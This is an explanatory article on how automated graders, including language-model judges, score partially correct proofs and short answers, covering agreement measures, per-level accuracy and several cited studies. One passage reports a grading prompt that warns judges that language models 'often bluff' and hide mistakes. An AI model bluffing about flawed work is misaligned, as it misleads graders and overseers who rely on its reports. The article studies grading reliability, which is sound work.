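# How well automated graders judge partially correct work

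## Automated graders and partially correct work

An automated grader is a program or model that scores work, such as an exam answer, a mathematical proof or the output of another AI model. Universities are trying such graders because marking one long exam can take hundreds of hours. AI developers use them because testing and training a model requires far more marks than experts can supply. Researchers assess a grader by comparing its marks with an expert's. Several studies have found good agreement on work that is plainly right or wrong, and worse agreement on partially correct work, which earns some but not full credit.

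In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put errors into correct solutions. One altered solution, to Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, has an off-by-one error in a step that reindexes binomial coefficients. On a strict reading, the induction fails from that step on. The human grade was 5 out of 7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded the solution 16 times, with a rubric (the list of criteria and points for the problem) and a reference solution (one known to be correct) in its input, and gave it 7 every time. In one run, it mentioned the error but called it a typographical slip.

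A grade of 5 fits the scale in *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), though 6 is arguable. On that scale, 0 means no progress, 3 partial progress, 5 "one small flaw", 6 negligible issues and 7 a perfect proof. Other flaws of about the same length lose many more points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for Problem 2 of the same contest that deducts one point for a minor gap but allows at most 5 points for a proof whose key lemma is flawed. The instructions to human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) are harsher about some gaps, depending on how hard the missing argument is. Skipping a step that follows without much reasoning loses a point, but calling a step trivial when it is not obvious makes the whole proof incorrect.

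Some grading scales leave little room for judging partially correct work. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified guideline with four levels, worth 7, 6, 1 and 0 points, though its human experts could still give any whole number.

### Kinds of grader

An answer checker extracts only the final answer from a response, compares it with a key, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The simplest checkers compare strings of characters. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grader errors, that such a checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Other checkers use numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. Luong and colleagues used a language model to compare answers, so that "all real numbers except -4" matches the same set in interval notation. Their checker disagreed with human graders on 9 of 800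 answers. For computer programs, the nearest equivalent is to run the code against a set of tests.

A judge is a language model prompted to grade work. It receives the problem and the work, and sometimes a reference solution, a rubric or both. It returns a score, usually with a written explanation. The reference solution and rubric can change the grade greatly. Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 grade a proof for a problem from the 2022 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. With a reference solution and rubric, o3 found an inequality that fails in some cases and gave the proof 1 point out of 7. Without them, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

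A verifier returns only "correct" or "incorrect", so it cannot give a proof partial credit, such as a score of 5. Answer checkers, program tests, and judges whose prompts allow only those two outputs are all verifiers.

Developers train a reward model, typically on human preferences, to give a response a numerical score. The model usually receives only the request and the response. Its scores can rank responses to the same request, but they have no fixed meaning as a grade of "5 out of 7" would. Some reward models score each step of the reasoning separately.

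These graders do four sorts of job:

- **Marking exams.** Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested 171 grader configurations on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken.
- **Scoring benchmarks.** Luong and colleagues built one grader for short answers and another for proofs, so that other researchers could score new models without hiring olympiad medallists. They still relied on human experts for their own main results on proofs.
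- **Choosing among answers.** A model writes several answers and the grader picks one. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs that their 0-to-7 judge picked averaged 4.14 points from human experts. A correct-or-incorrect judge picked proofs averaging 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. Much of the gap comes from ties, since a verifier that accepts both a 5 and a 7 cannot rank them.
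- **Training.** In reinforcement learning, the grader's score becomes the reward that shapes the model under training. In the grading prompt of *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to teach a small model to prove theorems, the judge gets a warning that language models "often bluff" and hide their mistakes in subtle places.

### Three cases that look alike

An incomplete proof may contain no false statements, and the grader has to work out how far it got and how many points that is worth. The rubric for Problem 2, for example, gives at most 3 points to a proof that carries out the pigeonhole argument (more objects than places, so two must share) and then stops. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that grading incomplete attempts is harder than telling correct proofs from incorrect ones, because the grader may be unable to finish the problem by the route the attempt took, and knowing a different route is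 not enough to grade the attempt.

A near miss is an answer that is sound except for one flaw that makes it fail, and it usually reads like finished work. The grader must find the flaw and then decide how much to deduct, and the disagreement is often about the deduction. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gives an example from electromagnetism, an answer with one incorrect substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as a minor numerical error, gave credit for the later steps that carried the error forward, and awarded 4 out of 5. The human marker awarded 1 out of 5, reasoning that the substitution invalidated the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

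A solution can also reach the right final answer through wrong reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a genuine error. A grader that checks only the final answer passes all 24. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases by why the answer is still right. Sometimes the error cannot affect the answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for |x|. Sometimes an invalid method happens to produce the right number. In a "miracle step", the correct value follows a muddled derivation without justification.

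Whether a correct answer with invalid reasoning deserves full marks depends on what the marks are for. Gupta and Joshi argue that, in training, a checker that rewards such work makes a mistake only if the designer wants valid reasoning rather than just correct answers. A low error rate for an answer checker is therefore poor evidence of how a judge will handle nearly correct work. Luong and colleagues' answer checker agreed almost perfectly with people, but they did not consider their proof judge a full substitute for experts.

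### Two claims about the middle of the scale

Automated graders are reportedly least accurate on partially correct work. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) found that automated graders of school biology answers agreed with experts less in the middle of the scale than at either end. A second human expert showed no clear mid-range dip in agreement.

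Automated graders can either underuse or overuse the labels for partially correct work. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes a test of the proof judge that Luong and colleagues built. The judge recognised about 92% of the fully correct proofs, but of the proofs that experts had labelled "Almost", it called 98 correct and 27 incorrect, and gave only 13 the right label. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) reports that as short written answers got harder to grade, errors became concentrated in the label "partially correct, incomplete", which the models seemed to default to when uncertain.

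People also disagree about how to grade partially correct work, so some of the automated graders' apparent error may come from the human grades. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, pairs of human graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was. Habibullah and colleagues' best configuration was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61.

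The argument for focusing human checking on partially correct work is that gross failures are easy to see and sound work needs no correction. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues add that a wrong mark may do more harm to students in the middle, who are still developing their understanding and can often make better use of feedback than weaker students can. They suggest letting the automated grader handle answers it places at either end of the scale and sending the rest to a person. But nobody knows in advance which work is partially correct, and a rule based on the grader's own score would not have sent the Problem 5 proof, which received sixteen 7s, to a person.

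### Measures of agreement

Suppose an expert and a grader each mark six proofs out of 7. The numbers are invented.

| Proof | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Grader | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The last three measures below need a pass mark, which here is 6.

| Measure | Meaning | Result for the six proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average distance from the expert's grade, in either direction | (0+1+2+2+0+1)/6 = 1.0 point |
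| Bias | Average of the grader's score minus the expert's | (0+1+2+2+0−1)/6 = +0.67 points |
| Exact agreement | Share of proofs with identical grades | A and E: 2 of 6, or 33% |
| Agreement within one point | Share of proofs with grades at most one point apart | A, B, E and F: 4 of 6, or 67% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with large gaps counting more | 0.90 |
| False acceptance rate | Of the work the expert fails, the share the grader passes | D: 1 of 4, or 25% |
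| False rejection rate | Of the work the expert passes, the share the grader fails | 0 of 2, or 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of failing work it fails and the share of passing work it passes | (75% + 100%)/2 = 87.5% |

A grader can have almost no bias and still misgrade individual answers if its overly high and overly low scores cancel out. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares three models on 3,041 student answers. Qwen-flash was lenient, with a bias of +1.28 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was strict, with a bias of −0.55. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a bias of only +0.06, but its mean absolute error was 1.22 points.

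Agreement within one point seems like a lenient measure, and it can be very misleading when most of the work has the same grade. In one of Mahdavi and colleagues' datasets, a grader that always gives the most common grade is within one point 56% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the proofs, was within one point 32% of the time.

Quadratic weighted kappa guards against that trick. Its formula is

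$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{G}{G_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $G$ is the average squared gap between the expert's grade and the grader's score for the same piece of work, and $G_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared gap to expect if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Squaring makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. For the six proofs, the average squared gap is 1.67, against 17.17 if the grader's scores were shuffled at random among the proofs, so kappa is 1 − 1.67/17.17, or 0.90. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a grader that always gives the same score gets 0.

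Ospanov and colleagues take a kappa of 0.70, a figure from educational testing, as a minimum for an acceptable grader. The invented grader scores well above this, even though it overmarked both of the partially correct proofs, C and D, by two points, because its kappa depends mostly on the proofs at the ends of the scale. Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, since it can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the work has the same grade.

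False acceptances and false rejections need to be reported separately because a grader can be prone to only one of them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a checker that required an exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser matching rule rejected 19 of the correct answers but accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

Yeadon and colleagues' study measures error detection mainly by balanced accuracy, which gives failing and passing work equal weight regardless of how much there is of each. Random guessing scores 50%. A grader can still score well while failing completely on one kind of work. Of the study's 237 physics solutions, 107 contained an error, and 83 of those also had a wrong final answer. A checker that compared only final answers, and did so perfectly, would catch those 83, pass all 130 sound solutions,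 and score 89%, but it would miss all 24 solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning.

The choice of pass mark matters at least as much. *The Open Proof Corpus* told its judges to pass any proof that would earn 5 or more. With that pass mark, the invented grader makes no mistakes on the six proofs, because both the expert and the grader now pass D. With a pass mark of 7, the grader's balanced accuracy falls to 62.5%.

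## Measuring accuracy at each level of quality

As the six proofs showed, one overall figure can hide errors in the middle of the scale. The problem is worse when most of the work is at the ends. In an invented example, an expert and an automated grader both mark 1,000 short answers 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Expert's score | Answers | Same score from the grader | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
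| 0 | 450 | 441 (98%) | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 450 | 441 (98%) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| All | 1,000 | 922 (92%) | 0.04 | +0.03 |

The grader gave full marks to 60 of the 100 half-right answers, yet its quadratic weighted kappa is 0.96. In a class with equal numbers of answers at the three levels, a grader with the same error rates at each level would have 79% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.86.

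Published results do not always show a grader's accuracy at each level of quality. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, used the same three marks for 902 answers from medical exams in Paris. Pairs of doctors reached kappas of 0.90 to 0.92 with each other, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.88 to 0.90 against the doctors' majority mark. The paper gives no separate figure for the answers that earned half a mark, so it does not show how well Claude graded them.

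Pooling different tasks causes a similar problem. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The models were highly reliable as a panel over the pooled items, but they agreed with each other much less on the benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation.

### The procedure

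To find out how a grader judges partially correct work, researchers have to measure its accuracy separately at each quality level, meaning each score the expert can give.

1. **Collect expert grades.** The expert should use the same rubric and scale as the grader. Li and colleagues found that a model's scores on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales do not always convert neatly into one another, and that models agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale. The sample also needs enough work at every level, which a random sample may not contain.
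2. **Sort the work by the expert's score.** If some levels have very few pieces of work, merge neighbouring levels into bands, preferably before looking at the grader's results.
3. **Compute the mean absolute error and the bias at each level.** Kappa and correlation are no use within a single level, because the expert's score does not vary there. To compare exams with different maximum marks, divide the errors by the range of the scale.
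4. **Have a second expert grade the same work independently.** Compute the same figures for that expert. If the second expert also does worse in the middle, the rubric may be ambiguous there.
5. **Put an interval around every figure.** Splitting a few hundred answers into eight or eleven levels leaves small groups.

The fourth step is easiest to interpret when one expert's marks serve as the reference, because the grader and the second expert are then compared with the same marks. Many studies instead use the average of two experts' marks, which favours the grader because averaging cancels some of the experts' errors. Suppose the grader and both experts make independent errors with the same variance, $\sigma^2$. The gap between the two experts then has variance $2\sigma^2$, but the gap between the grader and the experts' average has variance $1.5\sigma^2$. If the errors are normally distributed,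 the grader appears about 13% more accurate than an expert even though they are equally accurate.

Habibullah and colleagues corrected for this in their study of a computer vision exam. For each student they computed

$$d = \frac{|A - G_1| + |A - G_2|}{2} - |G_1 - G_2|$$

where $A$ is the automated grader's mark and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two human marks. If the humans give 20 and 24 and the grader gives 23, then $d$ is 2 − 4, or −2. A negative average means that the grader disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. For the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, the average was −0.54 points, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.36. Six configurations had beaten the humans on the simpler comparison. Three of them were still clearly better on this one, and the other three were about level with a human. Being better in this sense means being more consistent with the graders, which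 is not necessarily the same as being right.

Averaging human marks also creates some error in the middle of the scale. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that the average of several human marks is often a fraction, such as 1.5. A grader that gives only whole numbers cannot match it. This problem does not occur at the ends of the scale, because an average of 0, for example, is possible only if every expert gave 0. All the work that the experts disagreed about therefore has an average between the ends, and this alone could make an automated grader look worse in the middle.

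If a grader gives the right score to 7 of the 10 answers at some level, the 95% interval for its accuracy at that level is roughly 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, the interval is 60% to 78%. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval for an average error. Habibullah and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of 570 from their 570 students, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the average error for each sample. The middle 95% of the results gave the interval. Two humans disagreed by 2.61 points on average, with an interval of 2.37 to 2.85.

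The bootstrap fails when a small group contains no errors, because every new sample is also free of errors. If the model grades fifteen answers without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 18%. Having the model regrade the same fifteen answers repeatedly does not help much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few answers.

### Two biology questions

The most detailed results by quality level come from Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, who tested graders on answers from 152 Israeli high-school students to two questions. One asks how carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke makes exercise harder, and the other asks how anaemia does. Both share a rubric of ten yes/no criteria, each for one element of a full explanation. An expert in biology education wrote the rubric and marked every answer. An answer's quality level is the number of criteria, from 0 to 10, that the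 expert found in it. For every other grader, the researchers counted the criteria on which it differed from the expert.

They compared five graders on the full test:

- **A second expert** in biology education, who had marked some answers from an earlier group of students and had a short refresher on the rubric.
- **Three language models**, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each criterion had its own prompt with ten marked examples, five that met the criterion and five that did not. Each model judged each criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted.
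- **A fine-tuned model**, meaning one with further training on the task itself. The researchers took a Hebrew version of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and trained it on marked answers from 669 earlier students.

The table shows the average number of misjudged criteria for the question about smoking. The last column is a prediction for GPT-5.2, which the next subsection explains.

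| Criteria met, per first expert | Second expert | Fine-tuned BERT | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Straight line for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 0.70 |
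| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 2.44 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 graded complete answers almost perfectly and misjudged about one criterion in ten on the worst answers. On answers that met six criteria, it misjudged an average of nearly three criteria per answer, compared with 0.91 for the fine-tuned model and 0.43 for the second expert.

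Each level had about 14 answers on average. If the number of misjudged criteria per answer has a standard deviation of about one within a level, an average over 14 answers has a 95% interval of about 0.6 either way. That is precise enough to show that GPT-5.2 did much worse than the second expert at levels 5 and 6, but not to show whether it did worse at level 6 than at level 5.

On the anaemia question, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o had the same sort of dip, but Claude's results were very different.

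| Criteria met, per first expert | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.61 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.57 | 5.14 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 2.70 | 2.18 |
| Straight line for Claude | 5.57 | 4.89 | 4.21 | 3.88 | 3.54 | 2.86 | 2.18 |

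### How much of the dip comes free

A grader that is equally unreliable at every level can still appear less accurate in the middle of the scale, because it cannot give less than zero or more than full marks. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 7, a grader's error is −1, 0 or +1 with equal chance. In the middle of the scale, its mean absolute error is 2/3. When work deserves 0, the grader cannot give −1, so it gives the correct score of 0 instead. This reduces the mean absolute error to 1/3, and the same holds at 7. Exact agreement rises from 1/3 in the middle to 2/3 at the ends.

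More generally, if errors are equally likely in both directions and small compared with the scale, the mean error at each end is half that in the middle. So a study that finds up to twice as much error in the middle as at the ends has not shown that partially correct work is harder to grade. The cut-off also makes the grader in the example look lenient at 0, with a bias of +1/3, and strict at 7, with a bias of −1/3, though it has no tendency either way.

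When errors are larger, the effect reaches scores further from the ends of the scale. If the error is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2, its average size is 0.6 at the ends, 1.0 one point in from each end and 1.2 in the middle. Guessing produces the opposite pattern. A grader that picks a score from 0 to 7 at random is off by an average of 3.5 points for work that deserves 0, but by 2 points for work that deserves 3.

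Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' measure avoids the cut-off, since every answer gives the grader ten criteria to misjudge, whatever its level. It has a different pattern to rule out. Suppose a grader wrongly credits a missing criterion at a constant rate $f$ and overlooks one that is present at a constant rate $m$. An answer at level $k$ has $10-k$ missing criteria and $k$ present ones, so the expected number of misjudged criteria is

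$$D(k) = (10-k)f + km$$

This is a straight line between the two ends. For GPT-5.2 on the smoking question, the ends give $f = 0.11$ and $m = 0.009$. At level 6, the line predicts 4 × 0.11 + 6 × 0.009, or about 0.5 misjudged criteria. The actual figure was 2.96, so the line does not explain the dip.

The error rates might also differ from one criterion to the next, in which case the prediction need not be a straight line. But as long as each criterion has its own fixed error rates, the expected error at any level in between cannot exceed the sum of the errors at levels 0 and 10, because the grader can wrongly credit all ten criteria at level 0 and overlook all ten at level 10. For GPT-5.2 that sum is 1.10 + 0.09, or 1.19, and its error was higher than this at every level from 2 to 8. The fine-tuned model clearly exceeded its own limit on the smoking question (0.36) but barely did so on the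 anaemia question, where the limit was 1.35 and its highest error was 1.50, so its dip on that question may not be real.

The second expert also did slightly worse at the middle levels on the smoking question, misjudging an average of 0.36 criteria at levels 3 to 7 and almost none at the lowest and highest levels. On the anaemia question, the second expert did no worse at levels 3 to 7 than at levels 1, 2 and 8.

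GPT-5.2 misjudged 2.96 criteria at level 6, so at least one of its error rates must have been far higher there than at either end of the scale. If it overlooked criteria as rarely as in complete answers, it must have wrongly credited 73% of the missing ones. If it wrongly credited criteria as rarely as in the worst answers, it must have overlooked 42% of those present. The study does not report how many errors were of each kind. It attributes the dip in accuracy to mid-quality answers requiring more interpretation of the rubric, while very good and very bad answers give clear signals.

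Claude's results on the anaemia question fit the straight line fairly well: at level 5, the line predicts 3.9 misjudged criteria, and Claude misjudged 4.0. Its results at the lowest and highest levels imply that it credited 56% of the missing criteria and overlooked 22% of those present. Claude graded this question poorly overall, with no particular weakness at the middle levels. Someone who looked only at those levels would see large errors for both models and might wrongly conclude that they had the same problem.

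Errors on individual criteria can cancel out in the total. With Claude's error rates, an answer at level 7 would gain about 1.7 undeserved points and lose about 1.5 deserved ones. Its total would be off by only 0.1 on average, even though more than three of the ten judgments were wrong. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) found such cancellation in practice. Six language models graded 92 software design diagrams with a 40-point rubric, and most of them agreed better with teaching assistants on the total than on individual criteria. Such errors may matter little to a student who receives only a total, but feedback on each criterion will contain several mistakes.

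Errors can cancel in this way only when an answer meets some criteria and misses others. At levels 0 and 10, every mistake moves the total in the same direction. A study that compares only totals may therefore find a smaller dip than one that counts misjudged criteria.

### The same pattern elsewhere, and its opposite

Kortemeyer's earlier study, *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?* (2023), also found the mid-range dip. GPT-4 graded 25 solutions to a problem about a discharging capacitor, about 15 times each. It generally recognised the clearly correct and clearly incorrect solutions, but its scores for partial credit fluctuated more. On a scale from 0 to 4, it gave almost 0.9 points more on average than Kortemeyer did. One nearly perfect solution got 4.0 for its argument every time. Another solution, which reached a wrong number by plugging values into formulas,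 averaged 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.4.

This is weak evidence by the standards above. Kortemeyer was the only human grader, and GPT models had written the solutions. The cut-off matters here too, because repeated scores that average 4.0 out of 4 cannot vary. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Grévisse, which found that language models grading medical students' answers agreed with people more on completely right and completely wrong answers than on partially correct ones.

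Some of the 2026 studies found the errors elsewhere on the scale, or could not locate them precisely. In Habibullah and colleagues' exam, the best grader's remaining error was concentrated among low scores, where the human graders also disagreed more. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, on short answers to science questions. The model's most common mistake was confusing "partially correct" with "correct", in both directions. It was 76% accurate when choosing between two labels and 57% accurate when choosing among five.

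Some of that fall is expected, because a random guess is right half the time with two labels and a fifth of the time with five. Kappa, which allows for chance, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34, so the extra labels did make the task harder. But the five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant" as well as "partially correct" and do not form a scale from worst to best, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how well the model handles partial credit.

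A study of essays found the reverse of a mid-range dip. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, had a language model score stories by American schoolchildren from 0 to 4. They used about 100 essays at each human score in each of three school grades, which makes the levels easy to compare. These are the results for Grade 6, with a prompt that contained the task and rubric but no examples:

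| | Model gave 0 | Model gave 1 | Model gave 2 | Model gave 3 | Model gave 4 | Share right, by human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human score 0** | 30 | 51 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| **Human score 1** | 4 | 75 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| **Human score 2** | 1 | 11 | 75 | 13 | 0 | 75% |
| **Human score 3** | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| **Human score 4** | 0 | 1 | 52 | 46 | 1 | 1% |
| **Share right, by model's score** | 86% | 54% | 32% | 34% | 1 of 1 | |

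The model matched the human score on 75 of the 100 essays scored 2, but on only one of those scored 4. It avoided extreme scores, rating the worst essays 0.89 points too high on average and the best 1.53 points too low. Scores can't go past the ends of the scale, which also biases them in these directions. But that limit alone would make exact agreement higher at the ends, and here it was lower.

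One likely reason for the difference from the biology study is that the essay model chose a single overall score, so it could default to a middle score of 2. The biology models answered ten yes/no questions, which had no middle option. Whatever the reason, automated graders aren't necessarily less accurate on mid-range work.

### Sorting by the expert's score or by the grader's

In the essay table, the model looks accurate or inaccurate in the middle of the scale depending on how accuracy is measured. It gave the right score to 75% of the essays that deserved a 2, but of the 237 essays it scored as a 2, only 75, or 32%, deserved it. The rest included 19 that deserved a 0 and 52 that deserved a 4. The pattern is reversed for scores of 0, which the model rarely gave but which were right 86% of the time.

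Measuring accuracy at each expert score shows how the grader treats work of a given quality, and is the right way to decide whether the grader is unfair to students with partial understanding. Measuring it at each score the grader gives shows how far to trust a mark when no expert has seen the work, which is usually the case in practice.

The two are linked by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{expert } e \mid \text{grader } g) = \frac{P(\text{grader } g \mid \text{expert } e)\,P(\text{expert } e)}{P(\text{grader } g)}$$

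The term $P(\text{expert } e)$ is the share of the work that deserves score $e$, so accuracy by the grader's score depends on the mix of work being graded. Xiong and colleagues' essays had equal numbers at each level. In a class of 500, however, 20 essays might deserve a 0, 100 a 1, 260 a 2, 100 a 3 and 20 a 4. If the model grades essays at each level exactly as before, it will give about 300 of them a 2, and 195 of those, or 65%, will deserve it, which is double the earlier figure.

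Accuracy by the expert's score is therefore the better measure to apply from a published study to a new class, if the task, rubric and prompt are similar. It can then be combined with an estimate of the share of the new class's work at each level of quality. The result is still approximate, because answers that earn a 2 in one class may differ from those that earn a 2 in another.

The distinction matters for Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' proposal to accept the automated grader's extreme scores and have people mark the rest. Their table shows that answers deserving a 0 or a 10 usually got about the right marks, but it does not show that the answers the models gave a 10 deserved it. Some of those may have been flawed, like the Problem 5 proof.

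### A few examples or several hundred

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues attribute the size of the dip mainly to how much task-specific data a grader has. They gave GPT-4o between two and ten marked examples per criterion. On smoking answers at level 5, it misjudged 3.50 criteria with two examples and 2.40 with ten. The fine-tuned model, trained on 669 answers, misjudged 1.12. GPT-4o's overall results hardly changed beyond six examples.

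Examples made little difference on complete answers. Even with only two examples, GPT-4o misjudged at most 0.18 criteria on average, and none on the anaemia question. The fine-tuned model did worse on these answers, misjudging 0.27 criteria on one question and 1.18 on the other. Comparing the graders only on complete answers would have favoured GPT-4o, even though the fine-tuned model was better on the rest.

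BERT had more data and was also a different type of model, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. BERT was also trained largely on marks from the expert who provided the reference marks, so it may have learned that expert's habits. Two of the language models were at a disadvantage because their prompts had been written for GPT-4o by earlier researchers. That may be why the newer GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o, and it may have contributed to Claude's poor results on the anaemia question. Both questions concern cellular respiration and share one rubric, so they are not fully independent tests. Newer models have since replaced all three language models and would need to be tested separately.

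Habibullah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models before and after fine-tuning. They trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from two computer science exams and tested them on answers from other students.

| Average error across the five models | Computer vision exam (35 points) | Machine learning exam (about 65 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.54 | 7.95 |
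| After training on the other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| After training on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| Gap between two human graders | 2.83 | 5.19 |

The models improved even on an exam they had not trained on, so they had learned more than the answers to particular questions. In nine of ten cases on the paired test described above, training on both exams also made the models more consistent with human graders than the humans were with each other.

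In Xiong and colleagues' essay study, examples helped most at the ends of the scale, where that model was weakest. The best prompt explained what counts as evidence for each score and included example essays, with an analysis of why each earned its score. For Grade 8, adding the examples to that prompt raised the share of essays scored correctly from 53% to 81% for those that deserved a 0, and from 17% to 62% for those that deserved a 4. The share stayed at 86% for essays that deserved a 2. Together with the biology results, this suggests that task-specific examples help most where a grader would otherwise apply the scale most differently from the expert, which need not be in the middle of the scale.

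Habibullah and colleagues do not report the fine-tuned models' errors by quality level, so their study does not show whether fine-tuning improved the grading of partially correct work more than that of other work. Before fine-tuning, the models' errors had no consistent relationship with the gaps between the two human graders' marks. Afterwards, the models tended to make their largest errors on students whom the two graders had also marked differently, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.48.

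## Getting reliable human grades for partially correct work

Accuracy figures for automated graders are only as trustworthy as the human grades used to check them. Experts overlook errors too, and they can disagree about how much credit partially correct work deserves.

### How often experts agree about proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or had nearly qualified for it, marked 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two experts, who marked them independently and agreed 90.4% of the time. The experts could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which was especially useful for nearly correct proofs with subtle errors, but they did so for under 3% of the proofs. Since they disagreed on almost 10% of the proofs marked twice, they were probably often confident in verdicts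 that a colleague would reject. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most involved an error that one expert had overlooked.

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three experienced graders of graduate mathematics mark proofs for 11 problems in graph theory. Five models attempted each problem with two prompts, which gave 55 proofs per prompt. The experts first scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and then decided separately whether it counted as correct. On these final verdicts, kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. One pair's kappa was 0.77 on the proofs from one prompt and 0.48 on those from the other.

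Nader and colleagues say the experts disagreed partly because they drew the boundaries of partial credit differently. The two-step procedure may have added to the disagreement, because two experts who both gave a proof 0.5 could still reach opposite verdicts. But much of the variation could be chance. With 55 proofs, about a quarter of which the experts passed, each kappa has a 95% interval of about ±0.25. The average kappas for the two prompts, 0.68 and 0.61, correspond to raw agreement of about 88% and 85%, not far below the figure for *The Open Proof Corpus*.

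When experts give a score instead of a verdict, they choose the same one much less often.

| Human graders | Work graded twice | Scale | Same grade | Within one point | Within one point if both guess at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | About 180 proofs | 0–7 | – | 87.5% | 34% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by hand | 48 solutions | 0–7 | 58% | 85% | 34% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by a model | 50 solutions | 0–7 | 51% | 100% | 34% |
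| *IMProofBench* | 144 pairs of grades | 0–3 | 56.2% | 89.6% | 62.5% |

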